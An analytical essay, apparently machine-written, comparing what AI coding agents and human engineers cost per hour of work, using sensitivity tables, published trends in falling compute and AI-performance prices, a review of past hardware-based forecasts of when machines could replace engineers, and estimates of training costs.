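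| Input | 90% range | Human cost divided by machine cost | Share of variance | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review time per attempt (r) | 0.02 to 0.4 | 9.3 to 1.2 | 64% | 0.47 |
| Success rate (q) | 0.25 to 0.8 | 1.4 to 4.4 | 19% | 0.18 |
| Price of an attempt (m) | $1 to $18 | 3.2 to 2.0 | 12% | $62.50 |
| Cost of the employee (W) | $120,000 to $340,000 | 2.3 to 2.9 | 2% | $24,000 |
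| Productive share (e) | 0.5 to 0.9 | 2.9 to 2.6 | Under 1% | None |

The success rates roughly match those of OpenAI's agents on their worst and best kinds of task. Low values of r apply to work that automatic tests can check, and high values apply to work that somebody has to read closely.

The combined 90% interval runs from about 0.8 to 11, just over one order of magnitude, and the probability that the machine is cheaper is roughly 90%. This result is much less uncertain than the one based on the brain, but it applies only to tasks that agents can already complete, and the ranges for q and r are still judgements.

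The cost of review is added to the price of the attempt instead of multiplying it, so the effect of changing one now depends on the other. At r = 0.15, raising the price from $1 to $18 lowers the ratio from 3.2 to 2.0. At r = 0.02, the same increase lowers it from 20 to 4.1. Token prices therefore matter much more to a company that relies on tests for review than to one whose engineers review the work themselves.

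Success rates are also less stable than they appear in the table. Under the decay model, an agent with a five-hour time horizon completes 6% of 20-hour tasks, and one with a ten-hour horizon completes 25%. Doubling the horizon here quadruples q, a larger effect than doubling any other input can have.

### Published sensitivity tests

*Agile V* (2026), which describes a method for engineering with AI agents, includes a sensitivity table for its cost ratio. In the base case, a project that would take 104 hours of conventional work at $150 an hour, or $15,600, costs $611 with the new method, a ratio of about 25. The ratio is 10 in the pessimistic case and 50 in the optimistic case.

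These scenarios change four assumptions at once. Changing each one separately to its pessimistic value shows which matters most. Doubling the human time in the new method from four hours to eight lowers the cost reduction from about 25-fold to 13-fold. Shortening the conventional project to 80 hours lowers it to 20-fold, while tripling the AI's work or lowering the wage leaves it at about 25-fold. Four hours of human time account for $600 of the new method's $611 cost, and a tenfold rise in API prices would add only $34. The result therefore depends mainly on the assumption that four hours of human attention are enough.

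People also lose time while an agent runs. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) valued users' waiting time at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour and found that it made up 58–98% of the combined cost of waiting and API charges. This assumes that users do nothing else while they wait. In the office tasks of Wang and colleagues, agents took 12% as long as people. If the same were true here and an engineer waited through each attempt, r would rise from 0.15 to 0.27 and the ratio would fall from 2.7 to 1.7.

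Failure and price are also correlated. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), failed runs cost 1.27 times as much as successful ones and lasted 4.07 times as long. Estimating m from successful runs alone therefore understates the cost, but only by $1.62 per accepted hour at $6 an attempt and a 50% success rate, and the extra waiting could cost much more.

The largest published analysis of this kind, Herbold's *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), includes a cost that the ratio above leaves out. Herbold simulated two years of work by mixed teams of developers and agents, and searched for the cheapest team in each of 432 scenarios. He then fitted the logarithm of the cost as a sum of separate effects, which explained 93.8% of its variance. For each group of assumptions, the table shows how much more each feature cost under the most expensive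 setting than under the cheapest.

| Group of assumptions | Increase in cost per feature |
|---|---|
| Cost of bugs that reach users | 72.6 times |
| Agents' ability and price | 9.5 times |
| How quickly the code becomes harder to maintain | 4.8 times |
| Number of features requested | 2.0 times |
| Developers' skill and salary | 1.1 times |

Developer salaries ranged from $100,000 to $250,000 but hardly affected the total cost, because Herbold assumed that better-paid developers work faster and make fewer mistakes. Agents' ability also mattered more than their price. The weakest normal agents cost $2.28 in tokens per feature and the strongest $7.60, but the weak ones made the whole project 7.6 times as expensive. Raising the weak agents' price 33-fold increased the total by only another 25%.

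The figure of 72.6 compares a simple web application, where a major bug costs $25,000, with a medical device, where one costs $7 million, so it measures the difference between projects rather than uncertainty about a single project. Herbold also assumed that an agent adds bugs at the same rate as it fails a coding benchmark. Still, the size of the effect suggests that the comparison should include undetected mistakes. In the example above, each accepted hour saves $113. At $25,000 a bug, that saving disappears if the machine's accepted work contains one more major bug per 220 hours than a person's. For a large company's main software, at $300,000 a bug, one more per 2,700 hours is enough, and for the medical device, one more per 62,000 hours.

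## From a cost ratio to a forecast date

A cost ratio describes one moment. To get a date from it, forecasters assume that the machine's price keeps falling at a steady rate and work out when it will match the human's. If a machine hour costs G times as much as a human hour, and its price falls by a factor of a each year, then

years to crossover = log G / log a.

In practice, they count the orders of magnitude in the gap and multiply by the number of years the price takes to fall tenfold.

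AI Impacts' best-known forecast came from this calculation. Grace (2015) started with her hourly prices for three of Sandberg and Bostrom's brain simulations: $100,000, $1 billion and $1 trillion. These were three, seven and ten orders of magnitude more than a person at $100 an hour. She expected each order of magnitude to take four years, so the gaps would close in 12, 28 and 40 years, between 2027 and 2055.

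### Choosing a rate

The four-year figure comes from AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), which found that it had held for roughly the previous 25 years. Since the 1940s, FLOP per dollar had grown more slowly, increasing tenfold about every 7.7 years. The economist William Nordhaus found growth of less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and around 80% a year after 1980. A tenfold gain takes about nine years at 30% and four years at 80%.

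AI Impacts later checked whether the trend was continuing, using the prices and peak speeds of graphics chips from about 2011 to 2017. It found that the price per FLOP/s was falling tenfold only every 10 to 16 years. At that rate, Grace's earliest date moves from 2027 to between 2045 and 2063, and her latest to between 2115 and 2175.

Progress has since sped up again. Epoch AI divides the combined peak performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them, and finds that a dollar has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. At that rate, performance per dollar grows tenfold every 5.8 years. But it was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the trend depends heavily on one new generation of chips.

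All these figures are hardware prices. In *The plunging price of thought*, a study for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) instead measured the price of AI performance. For five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, he found the cheapest way to reach a given score at different times since 2023. The cost fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

The table applies these rates to a machine that needs 10^18 FLOP/s. The machine costs $2,000 an hour at the baseline price, 16 times as much as the engineer. The 90% interval for R from the previous section spans 4.4 orders of magnitude, and the last column converts it into years.

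| Trend | Time for a tenfold fall | Time to close a 16-fold gap | Width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 25 years to 2015 | 4 years | 4.8 years | 18 years |
| AI Impacts, 2011–2017 | 10–16 years | 12–19 years | 44–70 years |
| Epoch AI, hardware since 2023 | 5.8 years | 7 years | 25 years |
| Epoch AI, fixed AI performance | 11 months | 13 months | 4 years |

A tenfold error in F therefore moves the forecast by 11 months at the fastest rate and by more than a decade at the slowest. But these rates are not interchangeable, because the fastest one measures a different price.

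### Why performance gets cheaper faster than hardware

In the formula for a machine hour, M = p × F / (P × u), a hardware trend changes only p / P, the price of peak speed. The price of a benchmark score also falls when a better program needs less computation (F), when providers keep their chips busier (u), or when competition lowers their profit.

In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They found that the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. To remove the effect of shrinking profits, they looked at models that anyone can download and run, because competition keeps their prices close to the cost of the hardware. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left an improvement of about threefold a year. They attribute this to better algorithms, broadly defined to include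 better training data and small models trained to imitate large ones. Multiplying this by the 1.49-fold improvement from hardware gives about 4.5-fold a year, so utilisation, competition and differences in method would have to account for the rest of Epoch AI's 13-fold figure.

According to Roodman and Bye, an OpenAI reasoning model released in January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for 0.04 cents, about 725 times less. The cost of a given score falls fastest when the ability is new, at a rate of 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year after two years. The fall can also be uneven. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that the cost of reaching a given score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, hardly changed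 between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in the middle of the year.

Other researchers get very different rates, mainly because they measure different things. Zhu builds a price index from the list prices of hundreds of models, adjusted for their capability, and *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) does something similar but gives more weight to the models people use most. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* is the most relevant to engineering because it includes an analysis of Aider Polyglot, a set of programming exercises, though the data cover a short period.

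| Source | Price measured | Fall in a year | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | Tokens, adjusted for capability | 1.7-fold | 4.5 years |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | Tokens, adjusted for capability and weighted by use | 3.4-fold | 1.9 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cheapest way to reach a score | 5- to 10-fold | 12–17 months |
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a score | 13-fold | 11 months |
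| *Inference costs for hard coding tasks* | Cheapest way to reach a coding score | 31- to 3,200-fold | 3–8 months |

An index describes the whole market, while the lower rows apply to a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough. A company that stays with one model gains very little, since prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year in Zhu's data. Zhu's series for completed tasks shows no clear fall, but it can't refute Epoch AI's result because it covers only 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest for their score in Epoch AI's earlier data.

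The 13-fold annual fall in price applies only to scores that some model has already reached. A forecaster who takes F from the brain and then applies this rate assumes that somebody already has a program as good as the brain and is now making it more efficient. But Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best models rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because developers make them larger and let them reason for longer.

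If the first agent able to do an engineer's whole job costs $1,250 an hour, ten times as much as the engineer, and its price falls 13-fold a year, it would cost the same as the engineer after 11 months. At the faster rate of decline typical of new abilities, this would take about six months. The crossover date therefore depends almost entirely on when the first such agent appears, which cannot be predicted from price trends.

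### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of when the hardware would be affordable have been fairly accurate. Eder expected the crossover by 2006, and the hardware had become cheap enough by about 2009.

In January 2003, Eder published a more cautious version, which survives in a reply by mike99 (2003), *RE: Dating TEOTWAWKI*. Eder kept the $3 million value for a machine equivalent to one design engineer, but used a range of 10^14 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the human brain. The price therefore had to fall to between $30,000 and $30 per trillion FLOP/s, which Eder expected to take 5 to 20 years. Eder then added seven years for people to put the machines to use, and so dated the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence transforms the pace of technological change, to between 2015 and 2030. Mike99 thought the method reasonable but the inputs too uncertain to narrow down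 the date.

The hardware half of that forecast was remarkably accurate. The cheaper threshold, $30 per trillion FLOP/s, was due in 2023. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 that year at $30,000, so 100 of them, with a combined peak of 10^17 FLOP/s, cost $3 million. (This counts only the chips, and only 16-bit arithmetic.)

Moravec expected computers suitable for humanlike robots to appear in the 2020s, at about $1,000 each. By 2009 he thought it would take another 20 or 30 years, because progress had slowed since 1990. His original date was more accurate, since at the same H100 price, the computing power he estimated the brain to have cost about $900 in 2023.

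| Forecast | Computation for one mind | Expected date of affordable hardware | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eder, 2002 | 10^14 FLOP/s | 2006 | By about 2009 |
| Eder, 2003, high estimate | 10^17 FLOP/s | 2023 | 2023 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s | 2020s | About 2023 |
| Grace, using Kurzweil's estimate | 10^16 FLOP/s | 2019 | About 2021 or 2022 |
| Grace, spiking neurons | 10^18 FLOP/s | 2027 | About 2034 on the current trend |
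| Grace, metabolism | 10^25 FLOP/s | 2055 | About 2074 on the current trend |

Grace's dates were too early because the four-year trend did not last. The baseline price is a fiftieth of her 2015 price, but 11 years of the old trend would have brought it below a five-hundredth. The outcomes in her rows assume full utilisation, and the last two also assume that hardware keeps improving by 49% a year. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that $1 million would buy enough hardware to simulate spiking neurons in 2019, extrapolating from supercomputers, or in 2042, extrapolating from ordinary computers. At the end of 2025, the GB200s needed for this cost about $15 million, so 2019 was too early.

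In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil warned that even sophisticated commentators tend to assume the current pace of change will continue, and so expect too little. Since 2015, the price of hardware has fallen more slowly than it would have under the old trend, while the price of AI performance has fallen much faster than any hardware trend.

### Cheap hardware without the software

No machine could replace an engineer on any of those dates. A mailing-list message, *RE: Whats in store for 2008?*, puts the crossover even earlier. It starts from 10^14 FLOP/s for the brain and reduces this in several steps to 2.5 × 10^11 FLOP/s for engineering, partly because people evolved to gather berries and hunt rabbits rather than to design computers. An engineer who costs $80,000 a year then supplies about 10^14 FLOP per dollar. The PC in Eder's 2002 parts list, running for five years, supplied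 4 × 10^14 FLOP per dollar. By this estimate, a computer already cost a quarter as much per FLOP as an engineer in 2002.

Grace had reasoned that if the world passed human-level hardware without developing human-level AI, forecasters could rule out the idea that hardware is all that matters, and might reasonably expect human-level AI later than they had before.

The token counts suggest that the hardware was sufficient, at least for the tasks that models can do, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that the low brain estimates are wrong. A model with 100 billion active parameters, using as many tokens as GPT-5 did in METR's tests, needs about 6 × 10^12 to 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s to do a person's work. At the graphics-card price that the Foresight Institute quoted, $2,500 per trillion operations a second, processors that fast would have cost between $14,000 and $140,000. The arithmetic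 was therefore affordable, although the processors would have had far too little memory and nobody had the model yet.

Nobody could have made the program at that price either, because training a model takes far more computation than running it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computation used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, about 10,000-fold in total. So cheap hardware did matter, but for finding and training the program rather than for running it.

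### What extra computation could not supply

Carlsmith warned that having enough computation to match the brain does not mean having the software to do it. In 2022, Boaz Barak tried to estimate how far computation alone could go in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*. He assumed that a larger version of existing language models could do the work of an above-average employee in many remote jobs, and guessed that such a model would need at least 10 to 100 trillion parameters.

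A larger model also needs more training data, so a model ten times as large costs about a hundred times as much to train. Starting from $5 million for GPT-3, he estimated that training would cost $50 billion for a model with 10 trillion parameters and $5 trillion for one with 100 trillion. To estimate the cost of running the smaller model, he started from the speed of human speech, about 10,000 tokens an hour, and multiplied it by 10 to 100 to allow for unspoken reasoning and repeated attempts. This gave $100 to $1,000 an hour. The larger model would cost ten times as much to run.

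Barak concluded that useful general AI was probably achievable but would take more than scale. GPT-3 could take in only about three pages of text at once, so it could not build up experience in a job as an employee does. Errors also accumulate over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 steps without an error in only 36% of attempts.

Later models support his conclusion better than they support his numbers. GPT-5 probably had at most 300 billion active parameters, a small fraction of his minimum, and an hour of a top agent's work cost $18 to $45 in 2026. Developers achieved this partly with techniques that GPT-3 lacked, such as training models to reason at length before they answer. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best models have improved by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year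 for models that do not reason.

By late 2026, agents were doing a lot of engineering work, but not all of it. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's spending on coding agents was rising steeply, although the agents still failed at more than half of the company's longer research tasks when they worked alone. Epoch AI tried models on its own work, and none met its standard for employees.

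This fits Brown's 2002 reply to Eder, in which he described computers as amplifiers of human ability that let one person replace many at certain tasks. He couldn't foresee removing the last person until computers could think of useful work to do by themselves. Software would have to be much more capable for a company to do without engineers than for one engineer with agents to do the work of several, so the forecast dates for the two could be many years apart.

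### Paying for the training

The software also costs money to produce, and Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a leading model rises 3.5-fold a year. The table spreads Barak's lower figure of $50 billion over different numbers of copies. It assumes that every copy works all 8,760 hours of one year, that the developer then replaces the model, and that running costs stay at the baseline of $2 an hour.

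| Copies | Training cost per hour | Total cost per hour | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $571 | $573 | 0.2 |
| 100,000 | $57 | $59 | 2.1 |
| 1 million | $5.71 | $7.71 | 16 |
| 33 million | $0.17 | $2.17 | 58 |

The machine breaks even at about 46,000 copies. The last row uses Li and Bye's low estimate of how many top agents the chips shipped through 2027 could run. At that scale the training cost hardly matters, since even a model that cost $5 trillion to train would add only $17 an hour, leaving R at 6.5. But if the developer replaces the model after three months, the training cost per hour and the number of copies needed to break even are both four times as high.

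The training cost per agent need not rise with the total. The industry's capacity to run agents recently grew 4.6-fold in a year. If capacity and training costs both kept growing at their current rates, and developers used the same share of capacity, the training cost per agent would fall by about a quarter each year.

The training cost affects the date in another way, because a developer has to expect enough revenue to cover it before starting. Once the model exists, that money is spent, and competition can push the model's price down towards its running cost. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr made the related objection that AI companies make large losses, so some of the fall in prices may come from investors' money rather than cheaper technology.

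Competitors who arrive later pay much less. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly better methods reduce the computation needed to match an existing model. Its calculations give a 16- to 60-fold reduction a year, though the author's best guess is about 20-fold. At that rate, and with no change in hardware prices, a model that cost $50 billion to train would cost $2.5 billion to match a year later. The developer of the first machine engineer might therefore have only a short time to recover the training cost, which is a reason to charge a high price at the start.

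All these figures come from language models, and the brain suggests a much lower ratio of training computation to running computation. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes points out that a brain does about 20 times as much computation in growing from a newborn to a competent 20-year-old engineer as it does in a year of engineering work. Holden Karnofsky's estimate of the same ratio for AI was several hundred million.

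At the baseline price, a year of one copy's work costs $17,520. With a ratio of 20, training would cost about $350,000, less than the full cost of the baseline engineer for a year and a half. With a ratio of 300 million, it would cost $5.3 trillion, close to Barak's higher figure.

Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference. Some people argue that a brain of human size would ideally learn for millions of years, but evolution could not favour this because people die of other causes long before then. He thinks there is some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the difference, partly because people's skills usually level off well within a lifetime.

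The ratio determines who could afford to build a machine engineer. If developers have to train it the way they train today's models, it will have to be a mass product, and its arrival will depend on whether a few companies can raise enormous sums. If someone discovers how to make machines learn as efficiently as a brain, a small firm could train one for its own use, and the date would depend far more on when that discovery happens than on the price of chips.
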